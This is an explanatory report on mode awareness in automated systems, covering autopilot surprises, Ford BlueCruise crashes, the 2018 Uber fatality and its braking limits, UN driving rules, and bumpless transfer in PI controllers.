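One crew, for example, forgot to switch on the second autopilot during an approach. When they abandoned the landing, the first autopilot disconnected, but they thought it was still flying. It had already trimmed the aircraft nose-up, so the nose rose as they expected, and at first nothing contradicted their belief, even though nobody was controlling the climb.

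The models suggest different remedies. If complacency is the main cause, operators need to become better at resisting overtrust and continuing to monitor. The sensemaking model instead favours practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, and de Boer and Dekker also raise the possibility of redesigning the automation so that pilots can form a correct mental model more easily. They compared the two models on three points:

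| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a surprise reduce trust in the automation? | Possibly by a lot | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change |
| Who notices the problem? | An alerting system or the other pilot | Often the pilot, without prompting | 89% had noticed it themselves |
| What is the main cause? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation in context | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% poor system knowledge |

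De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits better on all three, but their statistical tests do not establish this. The tests for trust and for who noticed show that pilots did not spread their answers evenly over the options, but neither model predicts an even spread.

The answers about trust are weak evidence against complacency. Although 59 percent reported no change, the other 41 percent lost at least some trust. A pilot who has had several surprises a year for a decade may already have adjusted to them, so one more would change little. And a pilot whose own wrong input led to the surprise has little reason to distrust the automation.

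The 89 percent figure partly reflects how the survey worked. The survey covered events that had made pilots exclaim, so it could not include problems that nobody noticed, which are what someone using a complacency model would look for. De Boer and Dekker also inferred the prediction about alerts and colleagues from Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that complacency grows when nothing contradicts it. But a pilot could become complacent and still be the first to notice when the aircraft finally does something obviously wrong.

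The percentages for different causes can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Pilots could name several causes, and gave 315 reasons for 180 events. The 63 percent for system malfunction is a share of the events, but the paper's 12 percent for too much trust is a share of the reasons (38 of 315). As a share of events, too much trust accounts for 21 percent, and lack of situational awareness rises from 8 to 14 percent.

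De Boer and Dekker do not state the basis for the 24 percent who named a wrong input or the 19 percent who named poor system knowledge. It is probably also the 180 events, because if both were shares of all 315 reasons, these five causes would account for all but about three of them, leaving almost none for the other five options on the form. If the basis is the 180 events, too much trust ranks slightly above poor knowledge, the opposite of what the paper's percentages suggest. In a separate question about surprises in general, poor knowledge averaged slightly higher than too much trust (3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale).

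The argument then depends heavily on what pilots meant by "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker attribute most of these answers to poor understanding, because aircraft systems rarely fail. They may often be right, since automation that follows its rules can look broken to someone who does not know them. But surprises are also rare, at perhaps one per hundred flights, so faults could be uncommon and still cause a substantial share of them. Without maintenance records or a detailed reconstruction of each event, researchers cannot use the survey to separate real faults from misunderstandings.

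Their interpretation also gives reason to doubt the other answers. If most pilots who reported a malfunction had misunderstood the system, pilots are poor judges of what caused their surprises. They would be no better at recognising their own complacency, and might be reluctant to admit it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the general limits of self-reports and recall, but still regard the survey as supporting the sensemaking explanation.

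Both processes could be at work. The working group found that crews often skipped cross-checks of the automation because the systems were so reliable that checking seemed to have little benefit. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train pilots to be more suspicious. This resembles the growth of trust that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, although the working group also noted that crews had other urgent tasks to do.

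The tests by Sarter and Woods and by Mauro and colleagues are better evidence than the Dutch survey that poor knowledge is an important cause, because they examined what pilots knew instead of asking them to diagnose past events. But the tests did not measure complacency, so they cannot show whether it matters more than poor knowledge. The evidence supports improving pilots' understanding of automation, but it does not rule out overtrust as an important cause.

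### Looking at the mode display

Eye tracking can show whether a pilot looked at a mode display, which surveys and knowledge tests cannot. Researchers often calculate the percentage of time a pilot looks at each instrument, but a pilot may look at the mode display often and still not look just after the mode changes. In a case like Asiana flight 214, the useful measurement would be whether the pilot looked at the autothrottle mode after it changed to HOLD.

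Even a pilot who looks at a display at the right time may not understand it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite earlier research showing that people can look directly at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. They add that an operator may know something without having looked at it. For instance, a pilot might have heard a colleague read out the mode. These limitations also apply to using eye tracking to measure car drivers' mode awareness.

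During the final descent, Sarter and Woods cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the related symbols disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at that display. Sarter and Woods used no eye tracker and did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault.

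Such cases do not settle the dispute between the two models, because eye tracking records the same gaze under either one. A complacent pilot might look at a display without giving it much attention, while a pilot with the wrong frame might look at it and see what he or she expected to see.

Better displays may make modes easier to read. In a simulator experiment, 12 qualified pilots and eight aerospace engineers spent less time looking at a redesigned mode display and reported less workload when using it. The shorter looks could mean that the display was easier to read, but they do not show that people understood what the aircraft would do next.

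Researchers can test that understanding more directly by asking pilots to predict what the display will show. Sarter and Woods asked their 20 pilots which autothrottle modes they expected to see during the takeoff roll. Only five named both main modes, 12 named one and three named neither.

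## Do drivers know what their car's automation is doing?

Car drivers have far less training than airline pilots, and in Ford's own tests many misunderstood what a hands-free driving system would do. Researchers find it harder to establish how often drivers lose track of which mode is on, because they usually infer this from behaviour that could have other causes.

### Five modes in one car

A single car may now offer all the modes below, as Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out.

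| Mode | What the car controls | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Neither speed nor steering | Drive |
| Adaptive cruise control | Speed and distance to the vehicle ahead | Steer and watch the road |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | Speed and steering | Hold the wheel and watch the road |
| Hands-free supervised driving | Speed and steering | Watch the road, ready to take over |
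| Conditional automation | The whole driving task, in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |

The car may move in much the same way in the last three modes, so drivers cannot tell from feeling it hold its lane whether they should be gripping the wheel, or whether they may look away from the road. They have to check the display or remember.

Ford's BlueCruise covers the third and fourth modes. It combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and the instrument panel shows one icon for the hands-required mode and another for the hands-free mode. Drivers can also alter one part of the system while the rest keeps running. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how this works in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, drawing partly on its owner's manual:

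| Driver's action | What changes | What stays active |
|---|---|---|
| Steers slightly within the lane | The car accepts the driver's steering | BlueCruise |
| Accelerates above 80 mph in hands-free mode | The driver must now hold the wheel | Hands-required BlueCruise |
| Switches off automatic emergency braking | The car no longer makes emergency stops | BlueCruise and collision warnings |
| Switches off Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control | The car stops adjusting its speed to the posted limit | BlueCruise, with ordinary adaptive cruise control |

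Accelerating above 80 mph causes an indirect mode change, because a driver who wants to go faster must then also hold the wheel. Switching off emergency braking is a deliberate choice, but it does not affect whether BlueCruise is available, so the car can keep steering itself without that protection. Emergency braking turns back on the next time the driver starts the car.

The car's behaviour can also change within a single mode. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Below that speed, the car may brake for the same vehicle. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for no reason. The owner's manual warns that the system "is not a crash warning or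 avoidance system", but does not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

A driver could know which mode is active and have read the manual, yet still expect the car to slow for a stopped vehicle at 70 mph because it had done so at 60. The pilot of Asiana flight 214 made a similar generalisation about a speed safeguard that worked in most modes. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 also had design limits that were hard to see from the driver's seat.

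### How researchers measure mode awareness

Plum and Shi, of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, use an earlier distinction between two types of mode awareness. Type 1 is general knowledge of the modes and what they do, and Type 2 is knowing which mode is active now. A driver can have Type 1 without Type 2, for example by understanding hands-free driving but not noticing that the car has left that mode.

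Researchers test mode awareness by giving drivers questionnaires, tracking their eyes, and watching their behavior, such as how they react when the automation makes an error or whether they start doing something else. Each method has a weakness. A questionnaire after the drive mainly tests Type 1 awareness and memory, while a question during the drive may prompt the driver to check the display. Eye tracking has the same limitations in cars as in cockpits.

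Plum and Shi concentrate on behaviour. They imagine a driver who picks up the phone to answer a text from their spouse while using a system that requires hands on the wheel. An observer could not tell whether the driver believes the car is in a mode that permits this, which would be mode confusion, or knows the mode and decides the message is more important, which would be misuse.

Correct behaviour is ambiguous too, because a driver who is mistaken about the mode may do the right thing by chance or follow a prompt from the display. Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining several measures and checking for other explanations, such as trust, workload and willingness to take risks. They know of no standard method for measuring awareness of driving modes.

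Their paper makes an argument but presents no new data, so it cannot show how often behaviour misleads researchers. But other evidence suggests that the problem is real. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which drivers using hands-required systems received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at highway speed. Drivers reminded that often have probably not forgotten the rule each time. They may be ignoring it, or holding the wheel too lightly for the car to detect.

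The NTSB also cites a survey of owners of systems from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, 12 to 52 percent of owners were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. All of these systems require supervision, so the large difference suggests that design or marketing affects what drivers think a system can do. But the survey does not measure Type 1 awareness directly, because drivers can be comfortable with a risk they know about.

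Experts often group misunderstanding of driver assistance with misuse of it. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, funded by the brake maker Brembo. Thirty percent named "misunderstanding or misuse" of driver assistance as the leading source of safety problems. Separate questions would have been more useful, because misunderstanding calls for clearer displays and instruction, while misuse may call for stricter monitoring of drivers.

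### What Ford learned before launch

Ford tested how well drivers understood BlueCruise while developing it, by questioning them and observing their behaviour. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes the results, based on confidential company documents.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. If the steering failed and the car left its lane, drivers were supposed to take the wheel and bring it back, but one in four believed that Super Cruise would do this. Eighty percent missed the first signal to take over, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings.

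In 2019, Ford tested its system, which was still in development, on Highway 101 in California. Sixty percent of drivers wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back into its lane, and more than half did not press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10 percent did not respond to the initial warnings.

The mistake about lane position is a clear failure of Type 1 awareness, because Ford asked drivers what they believed instead of inferring it from what they did. The exact percentages deserve less weight because the sample was small. One in four of about 40 people is ten drivers, and even if Ford had chosen them at random, the true share could plausibly be between about 14 and 40 percent. The missed green light shows that this signal was weak, but it does not show that 80 percent of drivers would have failed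 to take over, because drivers noticed the later warnings.

Ford told the Journal that it refined the dashboard graphics and warning messages before the 2021 launch. It said that nearly 100 percent of test subjects understood the critical features after one drive, and that since launch neither customer feedback nor its own research has shown that drivers find the technology confusing. GM said that the 2018 study does not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

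Ford's point about learning is a fair reply to tests of novices. But understanding the features after a test drive is again Type 1 awareness. It does not show that drivers will notice a mode change months later, or that they have learned about limits they have never encountered. Customer feedback, like the surveys of pilots, misses confusion that nobody noticed.

### Two fatal crashes in 2024

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda at about 75 mph, killing its driver. The Honda had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate in San Antonio, Texas. Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of both. In both crashes, the recorded data showed no braking or evasive steering by either the Mach-E or its driver.

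The NTSB's final report, dated 31 March 2026, attributes the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, because he relied too much on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, cannabis may have made the impairment worse, and she was probably using her phone. The NTSB found that she had also relied too much on the automation and misused it, and listed her speed as a contributing factor.

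These findings do not amount to mode confusion, and some evidence suggests that the San Antonio driver knew which mode his car was in. During the recorded part of his trip, the car twice changed from hands-free to hands-required driving and displayed an alert to hold the wheel. Both times it detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds. After the crash, he correctly told police that BlueCruise had been engaged.

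The NTSB also ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor in both crashes, but the drivers may still have misunderstood its limits. Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, where the adaptive cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle, and the manual did not specifically mention this. The NTSB explains that drivers revise their mental models through use and may come to trust the car after many uneventful miles. Overreliance could therefore have rested partly on a mistaken belief about what the car would do. The available evidence does not show whether either driver held that belief, and the San Antonio driver declined an interview through his lawyer.

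The crashes also showed that gaze measurement can badly misjudge attention. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and warns drivers after they look away from the road for five seconds, but a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds could reset the timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, divided into three glances, and the system classified him as attentive. Over the last 30 seconds, he had looked away for 14 to 20 seconds and received two warnings.

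In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds. An image showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield.

Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, quotes Ford as saying that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford also promised to seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. Its reply does not answer the NTSB's main criticisms, which concern the design. The NTSB wants Ford to make emergency braking compulsory while BlueCruise is on, limit speeding more tightly, and detect both repeated short glances away from the road and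 phones held in the driver's line of sight to the road.

### The Toledo rollover

The Journal reports a different allegation about a new Ford F-150 pickup that crashed near Toledo, Ohio, in May 2025. A Ford engineer was a passenger while her husband drove. They say he tapped the brakes as he joined an exit ramp, but the truck sped up, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The engineer told Ford that her husband had earlier tried to turn BlueCruise off because the truck was drifting out of its lane, but it would not turn off. In a court filing, he blamed a "cruise-control malfunction".

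Ford says the truck's data contradict this. According to Ford, the driver had turned cruise control off, neither cruise control nor BlueCruise was active in the last 20 seconds before the crash, and the accelerator was fully pressed when the truck crashed. Ford attributes any confusion to his use of the pedals.

If the data are right, the truck was not resuming a stored speed, unlike Degani's car on the exit ramp. The driver may have pressed the wrong pedal. He may also have turned the automation off without realising it, then blamed it for acceleration he was causing himself. That would be an unusual kind of mode confusion, in which the driver believes the automation is still in control when it is off. But this is only a possible explanation, which nobody has established.

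Outside investigators have few ways to check who is right in such disputes. No US rule requires cars to record data about partial automation, and in San Antonio the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, declined to comment on Toledo because its investigation of BlueCruise was continuing. It has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise and Ford's other driver assistance. Ford says about three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them with hands-free BlueCruise. A report could describe a fault, a misunderstanding or a system working as designed, so the total is a poor measure of how many drivers were confused.

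### What UN rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to conditional automation and anything more advanced. Systems that a driver must supervise, such as BlueCruise, fall under separate rules.

The new regulation is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, participating countries have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. The United States and China take part in a parallel agreement, under which the rules are a template that each country may adopt or ignore.

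Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises draft rules that require a system to manage transitions between automated and manual control and to guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while it is driving. Manufacturers must also argue, with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft relies more on reviewing this argument than on fixed tests. Manufacturers could therefore justify different ways of showing which mode the car is in or confirming a takeover, and a driver who changes cars might have to learn a new one.

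The text also refers to whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving, according to a proposed amendment on *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Gaze can help establish whether someone is ready to drive, but the phone in Philadelphia suggests that it isn't sufficient on its own.

Germany and the United Kingdom proposed in December 2025 that a car should be allowed to fall back from automated to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN working group lists this transition, and the deactivation of automated driving, among the items that need amendment or improvement. Such a fallback would make the driver responsible for watching the road again while the car kept steering and controlling its speed. A driver who missed the message announcing the change might feel no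 difference.

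## What part did hidden design limits play in the 2018 Uber crash?

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had restricted when the car could brake hard, so it depended on the operator in the driver's seat. The operator was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The restrictions made her inattention more dangerous, but knowing about them would probably have made little difference in her case.

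The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

This timeline comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the software labeled unknown objects "other".

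| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects her; the software classifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and "other"; the predicted path switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
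| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | It classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The suppression ends; an alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
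| 0.02 | 39 | The operator steers left, which disengages the software |
| 0 | 39 | Impact |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, gave a different account, which news outlets such as KQED repeated. It said that the system recognized an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact, that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. According to the final report, the software could brake at up to 0.71 g in some emergencies, and it did sound an alert, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.

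IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* makes the opposite error, placing the alert at the start of the suppression. An alert then would have given the operator one more second, but the final report explicitly says that none sounded at that point.

### Why the car did not brake hard

The software used an object's classification and previous positions to predict its path. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

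Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and made a new prediction without them. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the same rule. Neither document gives Uber's reason for it.

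Even if the software had correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted immediately that she would cross. Its default prediction for pedestrians away from a crosswalk did not include crossing. It could predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Once the software predicted a collision, separate rules limited its response. It treated the situation as an emergency if avoiding the collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme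 manoeuvres. Ford gave a similar reason why its cars, when travelling at high speed, did not slow for stationary vehicles.

After the suppression, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to soften an impact. The NTSB gives no separate reason for ruling this out, but says that Uber treated the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

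These rules left very little room for hard braking. The same thresholds defined an emergency and limited the braking allowed afterwards, so an emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. Unless the situation eased during the one-second suppression, the car would not brake hard at all. The preliminary report's account of the practical effect was therefore close to right, although it described the design incorrectly.

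The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these limits mattered. When the suppression began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Tempe police determined that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. At the 0.71 g limit, it would have needed about 87 feet. The limit on how quickly braking could increase was even more restrictive, because the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g. If it had started braking immediately within both limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph.

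The one-second suppression alone therefore raised the impact speed by only a few miles per hour. The software missed a much larger chance to slow the car because it took 4.4 seconds after first detecting Herzberg to predict that she would be in the car's path.

### Volvo's own braking

The XC90 came with a Volvo system that warned drivers of a collision and braked automatically. Selecting autonomous driving engaged Uber's software and switched this system off, so the operator lost Volvo's emergency braking through an indirect mode change.

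Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber confirmed the incompatibility and acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' task would be.

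Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated collision warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before.

These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo's pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that for most of the approach. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided better evidence by driving the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would probably have made the crash less severe and might have prevented it.

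### What Uber taught its operators

Uber trained operators for at least three weeks. They practised responding to motorised dummy pedestrians, including jaywalkers, on a closed course. They learned to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and had to pass written and driving tests. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that they attended a daily briefing on the latest testing or software upgrades. The operator in the crash had spent 152 hours in autonomous mode and completed the route 73 times in that mode.

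The training also covered "the system's limitations", but the NTSB does not list them. Its final report and operations report describe what operators learned without mentioning action suppression or the rule against braking to soften an impact, so they do not establish whether this operator knew about either rule. The final report does call her knowledgeable about the system's operation and functionality, and rules out her knowledge of its operation as a factor in the crash.

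After the crash, an internal Uber review recommended more training to improve operators' overall knowledge of the self-driving system. The recommendation suggests that Uber saw room for improvement, but it does not show what operators had failed to understand.

The reports also differ on when operators had to intervene. According to the NTSB's operations report, operators had to take over for any unsafe manoeuvre, such as running a red light or entering another lane. According to a footnote in the final report, Uber expected them to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had misclassified something.

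An operator could see a person in the road but had no obvious way to tell that the software predicted the person would stay still. The tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement, and the NTSB mentions no display of the objects the software had detected or the paths it predicted for them.

Uber's engineers had written the braking rules, so they could have given operators a list of them. Such a list is impossible for failures that no designer specified.

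### The operator's phone

The operator's account with a video service streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction then.

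Knowing about action suppression could not have helped the safety driver once she looked down for the last time. She looked up about a second before impact, when there was almost no time to react. She did not see Herzberg and decide to leave the braking to the car.

A warning about the design limits might have helped earlier, by making the operator less willing to watch her phone. But she already had strong reasons to watch the road, so one more warning might not have changed her behaviour. Uber had trained her to expect jaywalkers and to be ready to take over at any moment. It banned phone use while driving and could dismiss operators for it. She and her colleagues said that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were in autonomous mode.

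Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule, even though supervisors rarely checked the video recordings. The NTSB attributes the distraction of the operator in the crash to complacency. Rules and training were evidently not enough to keep every operator watching the road.

About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert warned the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She then re-engaged it herself, so there is little reason to think she was confused about whether the car was in autonomous mode. Experiences like this may have led her to rely on alerts to know when to look up, but the alert before the crash came far too late for that.

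### An operator who watches and waits

Action suppression creates a different problem for an operator who sees a pedestrian but waits for the car to brake. The operator in Tempe did not do this, but the recorded timeline shows what could have happened in that case.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view by then, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. This limit seems cautious because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. By the earlier estimate, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact could just have stopped the car, so the driver would have had about 2.7 seconds to react and brake fully.

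An operator would have to spend some of that time deciding whether the car was already responding. The car was slowing down, from about 45 mph at 2.5 seconds before impact to 43 mph at 1.2 seconds, because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. An operator could have mistaken the slowing for a reaction to Herzberg. The one-second suppression period, which was partly meant to let the operator take over, then began without any signal.

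An operator who knew that the car might not brake hard for a person in its path would have a reason to brake immediately instead of waiting to see what the car did, even without remembering the exact thresholds. Knowing the limits could therefore make a real difference, but the crash provides no evidence about how often operators wait in this way or how much training would change their behaviour.

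The NTSB's calculation also assumes that a person supervising a car would respond like an attentive driver. In a human factors critique, Visual Expert faults the Tempe police for ignoring evidence that people perform much worse when they supervise a self-driving vehicle. It also calls the NTSB's report severely flawed, although that report discusses at length how poorly people monitor automation. The NTSB's estimate of the time available is better read as what was physically possible than as a prediction of how most operators would have performed.

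### Blame and redesign

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

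Investigators did not mention the braking rules by name in the probable cause, but they found separately that the rules increased the risk of testing on public roads, as did switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. Uber had also removed a safeguard about five months before the crash by reducing the number of people in each car from two to one. A second person might have seen Herzberg or discouraged the operator from watching her phone.

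The operator later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, according to Visual Expert. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

Uber resumed public testing in December 2018 with a substantially different system:

| At the time of the crash | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Braking suppressed for one second in an emergency | No suppression |
| No hard braking just to soften an impact | Emergency braking even if a collision is unavoidable |
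| Braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed | Braking can build up at 20 metres per second cubed |
| Previous positions discarded when the classification changed | Previous positions kept |
| No assumption that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk | Crossing treated as a possible goal |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking off | Both on |
| One operator, with occasional checks of video | Two operators, with an immediate alert if the one driving looks away |

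Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, early enough to prevent the crash. Uber ran this test itself, on a case it already knew about, and the new software included other changes, so the result does not show how much each change helped. But it is consistent with the timeline, in which the original software lost most of its time by failing to predict Herzberg's path.

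Uber also told investigators that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this does not show that the suppression had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

The new training covered the limits of both Uber's and Volvo's systems. Removing a dangerous limit is more reliable than teaching operators about it, because they no longer have to remember it in an emergency. Under the new arrangement, however, operators still could not easily predict which system would take priority if both issued braking commands, because that depended on the circumstances.

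## What motion and commands does an operator inherit at takeover?

An operator who takes over a machine inherits its motion and the effects of commands that the automation has already sent. The operator of Uber's test car disengaged its software 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. That gave her control of the steering and brakes but did not slow the car.

| What the operator inherits | Example | What can happen at takeover |
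|---|---|---|
| Velocity | A robot arm is swinging towards a shelf | The arm needs time and room to stop, even if the operator's hand is still |
| Trim or stored force | An autopilot has tilted an aircraft's tail surface | The nose rises unless the pilot pushes against it |
| A grasp in progress | A robot's fingers are squeezing a drill | A small change in finger position drops the drill |
| Queued actions | A policy has sent the next second of movement | The robot finishes the old movement or stops partway through it |
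| A mismatched control | A remote driver's steering wheel is centred while the car is in a bend | The car straightens and leaves its lane |

Operators can usually see how fast a machine is moving, but trim, grip force and queued actions are harder to see. An operator may not discover that a control's position doesn't match the machine's current command until the machine jumps.

### Switching without a jump

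The standard remedy for mismatched controls in process plants is bumpless transfer, which means switching controllers without a jump in the command sent to the machine. The usual example is a proportional-integral (PI) controller. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, where 94.4 percent of the controllers were PI.

Suppose that a PI controller keeps a water tank at its target level by opening and closing an inlet valve. The error, e, is the target level minus the measured level. The controller calculates the valve opening, u, from two terms:

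u = kp × e + ki × ∫ e dt

The proportional term, kp × e, depends on the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps changing until the error is zero. Once the tank settles at its target, the proportional term is zero, and the integral term alone holds the valve open far enough to supply the water the tank needs.

Suppose the tank's level has settled with the valve at 60 percent, while the manual lever is at 40 percent, where somebody left it last week. If the operator switches to manual and the valve follows the lever, it closes by 20 points at once. The level starts to fall even though the operator has not moved the lever.

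The operator could avoid this by moving the lever to 60 percent before switching, or a motor could move it. Alternatively, the software could respond only to the lever's movement after the switch. A lever position of 40 percent would then command a 60 percent valve opening, and the valve would stay where it was. But the lever would reach the bottom of its travel with the valve still 20 percent open, so the operator would have to disconnect the lever, raise it and reconnect it before closing the valve fully. The software could also change gradually from the old command to the new one.

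If the manual control is a number on a screen, the software can copy 60 into it. Not all definitions of bumpless transfer cover this change from automatic to manual. The course notes *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* define it only for the change from manual to automatic. Brian Hrankowsky, whose question opens *What is the definition of PID bumpless transfer*, writes that 99 percent of people in his plants use the term for both directions, so that the output also stays the same when a person takes over.

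### Integrator windup

The integral term can keep growing when it no longer affects the machine, which engineers call integrator windup. Suppose the inlet valve is fully open and the tank is still 5 points below its target. With an integral gain of 0.1 per second, the integral term grows by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points every second. After 40 seconds it has grown by 20 points, and the controller is commanding 120 percent from a valve that cannot open beyond 100.

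An operator who takes over at this point needs to start from the valve's real position. If the software copies the controller's command instead, the operator can reduce that command by 20 points before the valve moves.

Windup can also happen while a person has control, if the controller keeps calculating in the background. For example, an operator might hold the valve at 40 percent while the level is 5 points low. With a proportional gain of 2, the proportional term is 10. If the integral term starts at 30, the controller's output initially matches the operator's 40 percent. Forty seconds later, the integral term has grown to 50 and the output to 60, so switching back to automatic would suddenly open the valve by 20 points.

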